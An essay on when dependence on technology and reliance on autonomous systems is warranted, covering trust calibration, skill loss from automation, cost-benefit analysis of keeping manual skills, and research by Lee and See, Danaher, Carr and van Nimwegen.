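# Warranted and unwarranted dependence on technology, and reliance on autonomous systems

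## What it means to depend on a technology

A person, profession or society depends on a technology when they could not easily do without it. Nearly everyone depends on technology in this sense. Cities need pumps for their water and hospitals need electricity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* observes that contemporary society is held together largely by technology. Much of this dependence is sensible, but some of it is dangerous. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what separates the two, and the disagreement has become more important as machines have taken on work that used to need human judgement, such as finding a route, reading a scan or picking out a target.

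Here, "warranted" dependence means sensible dependence. People often use "reliance," "dependence" and "trust" interchangeably, so it helps to distinguish them before asking what makes dependence warranted.

### Reliance, dependence and trust

A driver relies on satellite navigation when she enters an address and, at each junction, takes the turn shown on the screen. Reliance means acting on a system's behaviour or output, in one case or as a policy, whether or not one could manage without it. If the driver can read a map and keeps one in the glovebox, then when the device fails she can pull over, find the road and arrive ten minutes late. If she never learned to read a map, she depends on the device, even though she drives in exactly the same way on an ordinary day. Dependence is standing reliance that would be hard or impossible to end because the skill, the substitute or the alternative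 is missing.

How much a person depends on a technology is partly a matter of how much time they have to find an alternative. Most people could probably learn to read a road map in a weekend, so a driver who can navigate only with a device depends on it only slightly over a month. If the device fails on an unlit road at eleven at night, she depends on it more, because she has no time to learn.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows Donald Norman's distinction between how well a person and a device perform together and how the device changes the person's own task. This distinction explains why dependence is so easy to miss. A driver with a navigation device finds addresses better than she would alone, but her task has changed from working out where she is and which way to go to following instructions. If the device fails, she is left with what she can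 still do herself, which may be less than before if her old skill has faded.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work still draws on, Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Our driver may trust her device completely and never use it on the way to work.

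*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points out that people also rely on things they do not trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports an example from interviews with students, who described AI systems as shallow, error-prone and bad at mathematics but used them anyway, because the systems were available at all hours and nobody was there to judge a silly question. One student, stuck at 2 AM, called AI the only option. Such interviews show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. A driver who cannot read a map may likewise follow every instruction from a device she has doubted since it sent her down a flooded lane. Asking people how much they trust a machine may therefore not reveal how much they depend on it.

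Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a device but cannot trust it. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner by breaking but hardly betrays them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, disagrees that devices cannot be trusted. When climbers speak of trusting a rope, they mean that they have stopped asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, because she tests it at every step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen adds that because people have limited attention, they have to stop questioning many things to get anything done.

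*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) offers a practical reason to prefer the wider usage, arguing that if only agents can be trusted, people also lose the vocabulary for distrusting a machine. In discussions of dependence, then, trust can mean expecting a system or person to perform while being vulnerable if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object is in fact trustworthy. After five years of correct directions, the driver's trust is still justified on the morning a new one-way system makes her map out of date, but it is no longer well-grounded.

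### A person, a profession, a society

So far this section has considered only one driver. Her inability to read a map is nearly harmless at that scale, because she can telephone a friend or ask at a petrol station. Her fallback, meaning whatever can do the job when the device fails, is other people.

When many members of a profession depend on the same technology, each has fewer colleagues to fall back on if it fails. An ambulance service might recruit drivers who have only ever navigated with a screen. Each is as competent as our driver, and on most days faster than the older colleagues who memorised the streets. But when the system fails, a driver who radios a colleague for directions reaches someone who doesn't know the streets either. No individual did anything foolish, but the service has lost a backup it had when only a few of its drivers lacked the skill.

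When a whole society depends on a technology, its users can also all lose it at once, as happens when a satellite signal fails rather than one motorist's handset. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS, of which the American GPS is the best known) supply time as well as position, and finance, shipping, railways and farming all use them. According to London Economics' *The Economic Impact on the UK of a Disruption to GNSS (2021)* (2023), a consultancy study for the UK Space Agency, many critical sectors depend on these signals without explicitly knowing it. Reliance grew over decades on the assumption that the signals would always be available, and London Economics describes it as moving towards over-reliance. When it published the study, the UK government put the cost of an outage at £1.4 billion for 24 hours and £7.6 billion for seven days, with disruption to the emergency services a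 major source of loss in the seven-day case.

The farming figures show how dependence differs from benefit. London Economics values satellite navigation to British agriculture at £524.4 million a year, or about £10 million a week, yet estimates that a seven-day outage would cost £223.6 million, more than twenty times the weekly benefit. The comparison is rough because an outage lowers yields, which also affects the food processors who buy the crop. Still, it makes sense that the loss would exceed the benefit, because farmers who have arranged their cultivation around a signal are worse off when it fails than they were before they had it.

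A person cannot opt out of a country's dependence on a technology. Someone who has never owned a navigation device still relies on ambulances that use satellite navigation. Nor could she buy a remedy such as a regional satellite system under British control, which was one of the options the UK government listed. A person can also depend on a technology without making the country more dependent on it. A hillwalker who relies only on a phone to navigate in the mountains may die if its battery runs out, but this does not increase the country's exposure to satellite failure.

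### Relying too much and relying too little

People can rely on a machine too little as well as too much, though discussions of dependence tend to assume that only the second is a mistake. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways people relate to automation. "Use" is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. It includes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against the evidence. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

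None of these words implies bad intent here, as they might in ordinary English. The driver misuses her device when she follows it onto a closed bridge, and disuses it when she ignores a correct warning about the traffic ahead. Her employer abuses it if he takes the maps out of the vans and sets delivery times that only the device makes possible, and she may have had no say in this. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse by the operator.

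They trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose an alarm detects 99 of every 100 faults and sounds falsely in only one of every 100 checks where there is no fault. If a real fault occurs once in a thousand checks, a thousand checks will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. The alarm is excellent by laboratory measures, but an operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven. Even good engineers design such alarms when they set the sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

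Lee and See give examples of both errors. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, likewise starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

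Over-reliance also differs from dependence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and over-dependence as a pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can lead to the other, and either can occur alone. A ship's officer who knows several ways to fix the ship's position, but uses none of them to check the navigation system, over-relies on that system without being dependent on it. A patient can depend completely on a well-made pacemaker without making any error of judgement.

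### Systems that advise and systems that act

Lee and See define automation broadly, as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers arrangements that put people in very different positions.

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or flags, while a person formally decides. Satellite navigation in a car suggests a route, but the driver still turns the wheel. Military software that searches drone footage for vehicles marks candidates for an analyst, who passes them on or discards them. Other systems act on their own. An airliner's autopilot flies the aircraft until a pilot takes over. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, when its crew sets it to automatic, the Phalanx gun on many warships tracks incoming missiles and fires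 without anyone approving the shot.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as either adopting a wrong output or delegating where delegation is undesirable. The typical mistake with advice is accepting a bad recommendation, while with a system that acts it is handing over the task or failing to take it back. In another of Lee and See's cases, pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320.

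Reliance on advice is also easier to study. Researchers commonly measure it as the rate at which people accept a system's suggestions, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks. That study instead measured people's intention to rely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer without it, so acceptance does not always indicate reliance. Reliance on a system that acts is even harder to observe, because it consists mostly of leaving the system alone.

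In practice, the line between taking a technology's advice and letting it decide is blurry. A driver who takes every turn her navigation app suggests, without looking up from the screen, is formally deciding where to go, but it would be odd to say that she is navigating.

### Socrates on writing

The worry that a tool will leave its users worse off is very old. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that inventing an art and judging its usefulness are different abilities, and that Theuth's fondness for writing has led him to claim the opposite of its real effect. He predicts that people who can write will stop exercising their memory and trust written marks to remind them instead. Worse, they will read a great deal without instruction and think themselves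 wise, so they will not notice what they lack.

Socrates adds his own complaint that a reader who asks a text a question only gets the same words back. He would still keep writing as a pastime and a store of reminders for old age. Coulthard and Keller (2012), in *Technophilia, neo‐Luddism, eDependency and the judgement of Thamus*, think somebody should still judge technologies as King Thamus did, and propose that information systems researchers do it.

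The passage now sounds quaint, and people often cite it to dismiss later critics. They argue that Socrates worried about writing and writing turned out well, so we can ignore people who worry about AI assistants. Danaher gives two reasons why this does not follow. First, technologies differ. Writing and AI assistants both help people think, but they change habits of thought in different ways, so specific criticisms of one need answers about that one. Writing let people preserve ideas, criticise them and build on them, and it is not obvious that turn-by-turn directions do anything similar. Second, the dismissal relies on hindsight. We find it easy to dismiss Socrates because we know what writing brought, but nobody yet knows what AI assistants will bring.

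Both reasons are good, but they only rebut a bad argument against the critics. They do not show that the critics are right this time. Thamus may also have been right about memory. Few readers today could recite a long poem, though most would say that writing was worth the loss. Whether he lost the argument depends on what one wants from a technology.

### Five views of warranted dependence

On one view, dependence on a technology is warranted when people gain more from it than they lose, including through its failures. Another view, which grew out of research on automation, holds that people's trust in a system should match how well it performs. Defenders of personal autonomy judge dependence by whether people who rely on a tool still form their own aims and make up their own minds. Others hold that dependence becomes dangerous when those who control a technology can exploit people who have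 no way to leave it. Some also hold that certain acts should be left to people, however well a machine might perform them. These acts range from the decision to kill to the best man's speech, an example that Danaher gives in discussing Michael Sandel.

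## Dependence judged by its costs and benefits

The cost-benefit view is the simplest of the five. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) defend it in two paragraphs of *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a long report for the US Office of Naval Research. They list "technology dependency" among the problems that robots might cause for society, alongside a new space race and the loss of privacy, but they are not very worried about it.

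They respond to the fear that people will rely on robots for difficult surgery or basic physical labour until nobody remembers how to do the work. They argue that this has little force as a general objection to technology, because the benefits often outweigh any losses. Calculators and spreadsheets may have made people worse at arithmetic, but people would still rather have them.

The comparison is persuasive because it includes a real loss. Someone who has forgotten long division has lost an ability, but hardly anyone would give up spreadsheets to get it back. If losing a skill were enough reason to reject a technology, we would have to reject matches and tractors too. Refusing a technology also has disadvantages, which are easy to overlook because nobody holds an inquiry into them. Lin and colleagues imagine surgeons who lost their skill because robots operated better than they did. Unless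 simulators were good enough, keeping those surgeons in practice would mean giving some patients the worse operation.

Lin and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a terrorist attack or an electromagnetic pulse cuts off an area's power, the surgical robots stop, and nobody can perform surgery because hospitals no longer train people to do it. They doubt that dependence would go this far. Arithmetic has not disappeared from the population, and individuals have not lost it to a degree that affects their lives, so they question whether a skill as artful as heart surgery would disappear. They also think people would still know how to dig a hole for a tree if robots did that work.

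They are surely right about the hole, but the survival of arithmetic is a poor guide to whether surgical skill will survive. Arithmetic survives because schools teach it to every child and anyone can practise it for free. A surgeon needs years of supervised operations, and if robots do the operating, trainees get none. The artfulness of surgery is therefore a reason to expect it to fade faster. The skill also has to survive close to patients, because someone with a bleeding brain needs a surgeon within hours and can't be helped by an enthusiast two countries away.

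However, the cost-benefit view could still justify dependence even if people lost the skills involved. If surgery disappeared as a human skill, better operations might still save more lives in ordinary years than would be lost in a blackout.

### Whitehead on saving thought

Lin and colleagues treat forgetting as a drawback worth accepting. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead thought that not having to think was much of the benefit. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), which Danaher quotes, Whitehead attacks the copy-book advice that people should make a habit of thinking about what they are doing. He held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

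A nurse who works out a dose on a calculator has more attention left to notice that the patient looks worse than he did an hour ago. Danaher argues for AI assistants on the same grounds. Mental effort is finite, so using it on trivial matters leaves less for important ones. Because assistants reduce the effort that trivial matters take, it would be good to hand more of these matters over to them.

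If this is right, the benefits of a technology include whatever people do with the attention it frees, and counting only faster sums would undervalue the calculator. But the argument holds only if people can use the attention they save for something better, and actually do so.

### Carr's degeneration argument

In *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Carr (2013) doubts that they will. He grants that much of history supports Whitehead, going back to the lever and the wheel. But when Whitehead wrote, machines mostly took over well-defined, repetitive jobs such as weaving cloth or adding numbers. Software now takes over analysis, judgement and even decisions, which may leave its operator entering data and watching for failures. In that case, people have handed over the thinking that Whitehead wanted them to save their strength for.

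Carr also objects to what automation does to the people who use it. He rejects what scholars of automation call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine replaces one part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged. Part of what changes is how much people learn. Since the late 1970s psychologists have documented a "generation effect", in which people remember words better when they have to call them to mind than when they only read them. Later studies found something similar for understanding and problem solving. If effort builds knowledge, a tool that removes the effort should leave people knowing less, which Danaher calls the degeneration effect. To use Whitehead's metaphor, horses that never leave the stable get unfit instead of staying fresh for the decisive charge.

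Carr cites a study in which Australian researchers tested accountants from three international firms. Two of the firms used software that recommended the risks to include in a client's audit file. At the third, accountants had to assess a list of possible risks and choose for themselves, and they showed a significantly stronger understanding of risk. This fits Carr's argument, but firms that buy different software may also recruit and train differently. An experiment that assigns people to different software avoids this problem.

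### Van Nimwegen's puzzle experiment

Carr relies on such an experiment, which *Can more help be worse?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf, 2004) describes in full. The researchers gave 30 people a disguised version of an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river. In their version, players use a dish to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another. The dish holds at most three balls and cannot move empty. Wherever there are yellow balls, blue ones must not outnumber them. The shortest solution takes 11 moves, and at one point the player has to make a move that looks like a step backwards.

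Fifteen people used software that greyed out the controls for any illegal move. The other fifteen could click any move, but an illegal one triggered an error message and they had to undo it. Both groups could look up the rules at any time. Everyone solved the puzzle nine times from different starting positions.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues predicted that people with the helpful software would make quicker progress at first, but they did not find this, contrary to Carr's account and Danaher's similar one. After about four attempts, both groups were, on average, solving the puzzle quickly and in the minimum number of moves. They also did about equally well when asked to judge particular positions, scoring 5.8 out of 7 with assistance and 6.2 without. The clear difference was that everyone in the unassisted group could pick out the central rule about blue and yellow balls from a list, while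 only 60% of the assisted group could, and the rest had learned to solve the puzzle without knowing its main rule.

Eight months later the researchers retested 14 of the participants, seven from each group, this time without letting them consult the rules. Those who had originally worked without help took an average of 432 seconds to reach their first solution, while those who had been helped took 778. After that first success both groups performed equally well again. Everyone then had eight minutes on a version with three missionaries and three cannibals travelling in the opposite direction. The unassisted group solved it 4.14 times on average and the assisted group 1.43 times.

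Each group had only seven people. The difference in solving time is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that assistance helped, and van Nimwegen and colleagues call the work a pilot. But later experiments had similar results. In *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2005) gave similar puzzles to 32 students and told half of them to plan carefully. Assistance again made no difference to speed or to the number of puzzles solved. On three questions about the rules, the unassisted students averaged 1.95 correct answers and the assisted students 1.0. Students told to plan used fewer moves only if they had no assistance. Van Nimwegen, Burgos and colleagues (2006) used a more realistic task, planning a conference, and again found that people planned more and reached smarter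 solutions when the software gave them less help.

It is reasonable to conclude that some kinds of help leave people understanding a task less well, but this does not refute Whitehead. Nobody gave the participants anything more important to think about with the effort they saved, so the experiments cannot show whether they would have used it well. The greyed-out controls also brought no measurable benefit. An aid that reduces understanding somewhat and brings no benefit is not worth using on any view that weighs benefits against harms, but calculators are not that kind of aid.

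The eight-month result also shows that the harm from dependence can be small. People who had relied on the software took about six minutes longer to reach their first solution, but after that they did as well as anyone. That delay hardly matters in a puzzle but could matter a great deal to a pilot.

### Danaher's reply

Danaher concedes to Carr that people get worse at tasks they hand over. He denies that this alone makes handing them over a mistake, because some tasks are not worth being good at. His example is household budgeting, which he finds mind-numbingly boring and has repeatedly failed to keep up. Since his bank began sorting his spending automatically and suggesting ways to save, he has stopped trying to track it in his head, and he saves more money each month.

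Danaher argues that to make a general case against assistance, Carr would have to show that the damage spreads beyond the task, or that people's wider surroundings make it much worse. Carr and others have tried, arguing that the internet has already made people too distracted for serious thought, so AI assistants would weaken minds that are already weak. Danaher cites research by Clifford Nass suggesting that people who live and work amid constant distraction find it harder to focus when they need to. He thinks this makes the argument harder to answer. But the argument is about distraction, and showing that a budgeting tool adds to distraction would take further evidence. An assistant that handled interruptions might reduce it.

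Danaher also points to a benefit that Carr and Whitehead miss. In research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, people who were short of money did worse on measures of reasoning and self-control, apparently because the shortage took up so much of their attention. A parent on a low income who can leave an assistant to remember when each bill is due may think better about everything else.

Danaher concludes that, in personal use, it is probably best to avoid an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefit is slight. Budgeting meets none of these conditions for him. Reading philosophy and reflecting on it might meet all three if the assistant would only save him a few minutes by summarising an article. When a case doesn't meet all three conditions, he thinks people can overstate the harm.

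The rule requires all three conditions at once, so it rules out very little. Under it, a hospital would never have to avoid a surgical robot, because the practical benefit is large. That may be the right answer, but the rule doesn't cover whether the hospital should keep its surgeons in practice. Danaher deals with breakdowns separately. He says that whether to keep up an independent ability depends on how likely one is to lose the technology and how bad the loss would be. He suspects that total disconnection is now so rare that much of this effort would be wasted.

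### How much practice is worth paying for

Suppose a hospital's automated system brings benefits worth 100 units a year. An outage costs 3,000 units if nobody can do the work by hand, but only 500 if staff have practised doing it. Practice costs 30 units a year, including staff time and slower work.

If the chance of an outage in any year is *p*, the system is worth 100 − 3,000*p* a year on average without practice and 70 − 500*p* with it.

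| Yearly risk of an outage | Net value without practice | Net value with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 65 |
| 2% | 40 | 60 |
| 4% | −20 | 50 |

Practice saves 2,500 units in each outage, so it is worthwhile once the yearly risk of an outage exceeds 30/2,500, or 1.2%. A hospital that does not practise would be better off without the system if the risk exceeds about 3.3%. Practice raises that threshold to 14%.

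On the cost-benefit view, if the annual risk of failure is 1%, the hospital should let its staff lose the skill. It would then depend fully on the system, and that dependence would be warranted. At 4%, the same dependence would be a mistake, even with the same system and staff. The system would still work perfectly in 24 years out of 25, and in each of those years the hospital's decision to cut the training budget would look sensible.

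The example also shows that Carr and Danaher need an estimate of the risk, *p*, to settle their disagreement, and neither gives one. Some enthusiasts say that the cure for imperfect automation is total automation, and Carr replies that no machine is infallible. He is right, but this shows only that *p* is greater than zero, and practice is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1.2%. Danaher's remark that disconnection is rare is also incomplete, because a 2% risk is low by most standards but still makes practice worthwhile.

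Dependence can be worthwhile even when an outage would be expensive, as with satellite navigation in British farming. On London Economics' figures, a seven-day outage would cost farming less than half of what it gains from the signals in a year. Such outages would have to happen roughly more than twice a year before farmers lost more than they gained, though a cheap fallback might still be worth having.

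Carr suggests that software could give people practice by handing control back to them at frequent but irregular intervals, or by making them repeat difficult tasks. Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf (2004), in *The Over-Assisting Interface*, give the example of staff who must shut down part of a factory when the computer that normally guides them has failed. These staff need to know the task well beforehand.

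### Failures that hit everyone at once

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of an outage every year. If their systems fail independently, about one hospital has an outage in an average year, and the other 99 can take its patients. If they all share a power grid or a software supplier, all 100 could instead fail at once, about once a century. The average number of outages per year would be the same, but no hospital would be able to take the others' patients.

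The 2003 blackout in the eastern United States and Canada was a failure of this second kind. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) describes how a single fallen tree set off a cascade of computer-initiated blackouts that affected tens of millions of customers, some of them for weeks. People had practically no time to intervene. The same paper repeats the 2008 passage on dependency almost word for word, without connecting it to the blackout.

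A defender of the cost-benefit view can reply that this is a reason to use the right numbers. If a general failure would cost each unpractised hospital 12,000 units instead of 3,000, then at a risk of 1% the system is worth −20 a year without practice. With practice it is still worth 65, if practised staff can hold the cost to 500. Practice is then worthwhile at any risk above about 0.26%. Not every hospital has to bear the expense, since a region might keep a few well-trained teams and send them where they are needed. I also see nothing in the view that stops a government from giving extra weight to one enormous loss if it fears that more than many small ones.

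The harder problem is that nobody knows *p* for rare failures. In the invented example, the best policy changes completely between 1% and 4%. But a hospital that has gone thirty years without an outage can't tell from its own record whether its yearly risk is 1% or 4%, because a system has about a 74% chance of running that long without an outage at the lower risk and about a 29% chance at the higher one.

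But it can compare the two mistakes. If it pays for practice and the risk turns out to be 1%, it wastes 5 units a year. If it skips practice and the risk is 4%, it is 70 units a year worse off. A manager who thought risks of 1%, 2% and 4% equally likely should expect a net value of about 58 with practice and 30 without, so she should pay for the practice.

Lin and colleagues considered a more drastic response, a precautionary principle that would slow or halt work on robots until people had dealt with the possible catastrophes. In 2008 they thought most of the dangers were too distant to justify this, and proposed studying them while development continued. Waiting is risky when the danger is lost skills. Training a surgeon takes years and requires other surgeons, so a hospital that starts only when a blackout looks likely will start too late.

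### Losses that fall on other people

In February 2009 a commuter aircraft crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Official investigators blamed pilot error, and Carr sees the crash as a sign of what reliance on autopilots does to pilots. Unlike the person in the house, the passengers had chosen to fly. A calculation that only adds up gains and losses leaves out this difference.

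The difference also affects what operators choose. Suppose that the invented hospital bears only a fifth of the cost of an outage, and its patients bear the rest. An outage then costs the hospital 600 units without practice and 100 with it, so practice benefits the hospital overall only if the yearly risk exceeds 6%. At a risk of 4%, the system's net value to the hospital is 76 without practice and 66 with it. For the hospital and its patients together, the figures are still −20 and 50. Honest managers who calculate correctly could therefore choose a policy that leaves the hospital and its patients, taken together, worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system. Carr says that businesses would rarely accept the loss of speed and productivity that learning requires, and one reason is that others bear much of the cost of an outage.

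One reply is that the law should make the hospital pay patients the full cost of an outage, which would bring its own threshold for practice back down to 1.2%. Another is that, over a lifetime, most people both benefit from such systems and bear their risks. The householder under the flight path probably flies too, or receives parcels that came by air, and might well have agreed in advance to a system that carried a tiny risk to everyone.

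These replies work fairly well for civil aviation but badly for war. Lin and colleagues warn that quick robotic victories could push a desperate enemy to attack the public in new ways, and that other countries would copy the machines. The residents of an occupied city may bear many of the risks of robot patrols, share few of the benefits and have no court in which to sue. A defender of the cost-benefit view cannot explain why that matters just by adding up gains and losses, and also needs some principle about who may impose risks on whom. Danaher avoids the difficulty by limiting his paper to personal uses of AI.

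### Goods that are hard to price

A cost-benefit calculation may leave out some losses. The New Atlantis's review of Carr's book *The Glass Cage* argues that most of what people stand to lose from automation is hard to measure, such as a sense of agency or the exercise of a skill that gives life meaning. (The autonomy view addresses whether people also lose the ability to govern their own lives.) The losses also happen gradually, so no one ever decides to accept them.

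The reviewers' example is writing software. Early spell-checkers highlighted mistakes and left the writer to fix them, which taught her a little spelling. Autocorrect fixed them without telling her. Predictive text then suggested what she might say next. Each change saved a little time, and refusing any one of them for the sake of one's character would have been odd. But someone who accepts them all may end up sending her friends messages made of her own clichés. The reviewers admit that their own spelling has become worse and that people disagree about whether this matters.

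A defender of the cost-benefit view can answer that goods that are hard to value can still be weighed against others. People weigh such goods against time and money whenever they decide whether to bake a cake or buy one. The calculation also does not always need an exact figure. In the invented example with a 1% risk, going without practice is better by only 5 units a year. If the staff value being able to do their own jobs at more than that, the hospital should keep the practice, whether the true value is 10 or 50. Danaher's rule likewise includes the intrinsic value of a task without putting a number on it.

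This is a good answer as long as people can tell what the skill is worth to them, but dependence may change their opinion. Someone who never learned to cook may honestly say that she doesn't miss it, and a survey would then record no loss. It would be better to ask people who have lived both ways, as John Stuart Mill proposed for comparing pleasures. That is easy soon after a technology arrives, but after two generations there may be nobody left to ask.

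## Dependence judged by whether trust matches reliability

A technology can be worth having and still do harm because its users trust it at the wrong moments. Researchers on automation have therefore developed a different standard, under which reliance is warranted when it follows from a person's trust and that trust is proportional to the system's trustworthiness. The standard suits pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, who rarely choose which machines their employers buy but decide many times a day whether to rely on them.

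Suppose an agronomist sorts photographs of seedlings into crops and weeds, and a machine sprays the plants she marks as weeds. A program suggests an answer for each photograph, which she can accept or overrule. Its makers trained it mostly on pictures from lowland farms, so it does very well on those and less well on pictures from hill farms. How far should she rely on it?

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

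Lee and See distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they ask whether someone trusts a machine too much. One is calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. If the agronomist expects the program to be right nine times in ten, and it is, she is well calibrated. Expecting more can lead to misuse, and expecting less can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. She might try five programs whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 95% and expect about 80% from each. Her trust would be roughly right on average but would not help her choose among them.

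Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular situation. Her trust has high functional specificity if she trusts the program on beet but doubts it on grasses. It has high temporal specificity if she becomes warier as soon as a batch arrives from a hill farm, and low temporal specificity if she changes her mind only after a bad season. Good calibration can hide a lack of specificity. If the program is right 90% of the time overall and she expects 90% everywhere, her trust would look perfect in a survey, even though she would trust the program too much in the hills and too little in the lowlands.

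People can also trust machines a great deal and still match that trust to the machines' reliability. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

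Lee and See say trust should rest on a machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. An agronomist who knows only the program's record has no warning when the first hill photographs arrive, but one who knows which farms its makers trained it on can be careful before it makes a mistake.

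### Trust that has the right cause

A person can also have the right amount of trust by luck. Suppose the agronomist expects 90% accuracy from any program with a well-designed screen. This program has one and happens to be 90% accurate, so her trust matches its reliability. But she would have expected the same accuracy from a program that guessed at random, if its screen were as well designed.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. On their account, a person trusts a system to keep a certain contract if she believes it can and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it doesn't. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually keep it. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change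 how much she trusts it. Otherwise, it is unwarranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when it comes from the system's actual inability to keep the contract.

Jacovi and colleagues use "contract" to mean whatever a person expects of the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. They insist on making it explicit because a system can be trustworthy in one respect but not in another. Even when the contract is accuracy, a program that does no better than chance overall may deserve trust on some cases, provided its user can recognise the kind of case it usually gets right. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes, which is close to what Lee and See mean by specificity.

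The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it is, and measure trust again. They might make the system worse, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. To test the agronomist, they could swap her program for one that is right 60% of the time, without changing what the screen looks like. If she still expects 90% accuracy after comparing a few hundred of its answers with what grew in the field, her trust did not depend on the program's accuracy.

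This is a good test of whether trust matches reliability only by luck, but it doesn't replace calibration. Someone who expects 99% accuracy from a program that is 90% accurate, and 89% from one that is 80% accurate, would pass while trusting both programs too much. The result also depends on what people get to see. If nobody tells the agronomist what grew, their trust won't change however careful they are, and many systems give no sign when they have failed. The test is also hard to run. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user faces a risk, so experiments with trivial tasks don't measure it. But where the risk is real, as in a hospital, researchers can hardly make the system worse in secret to see whether the doctors notice.

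Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reaches its answers and finding that this matches one's idea of sound reasoning. The agronomist might learn that the program, like her, goes by the shape of the first leaves. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as its record in use or its score on a test, and Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A score supports trust only if it measures what the user cares about, the test cases resemble the ones she will meet, and conditions don't drift afterwards. A test on ten thousand lowland photographs would give the agronomist almost no evidence of how well the program works in the hills.

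### Relying on experts one cannot check

Most people can neither follow a complicated system's reasoning nor test it properly, so they take somebody else's word for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observed that he took other people's word all the time. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, but he had no evidence for any of it. As Almassi (2007) summarises in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too big, and one person's time and intellect are too limited.

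Hardwig argued that such beliefs can be rational. A patient may have good reason to think that his cardiologist has good reasons for her diagnosis. That gives him a good reason to accept it, even if he has never seen the evidence and wouldn't understand it. If he worked out the diagnosis himself instead, he would replace a well-founded opinion with a badly founded one. So reliance can be warranted even when the person relying can't check the answer, and refusing to rely can be less rational.

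Hardwig's argument is weakest in its claim that the patient has no evidence. If that were so, it would be hard to say why he is better placed than somebody who believes a quack. Almassi seems right to keep Hardwig's point about how much people need experts but reject the claim about evidence. The cardiologist's training and record are evidence that what she says about this heart is true, even though they reveal nothing about how hearts work.

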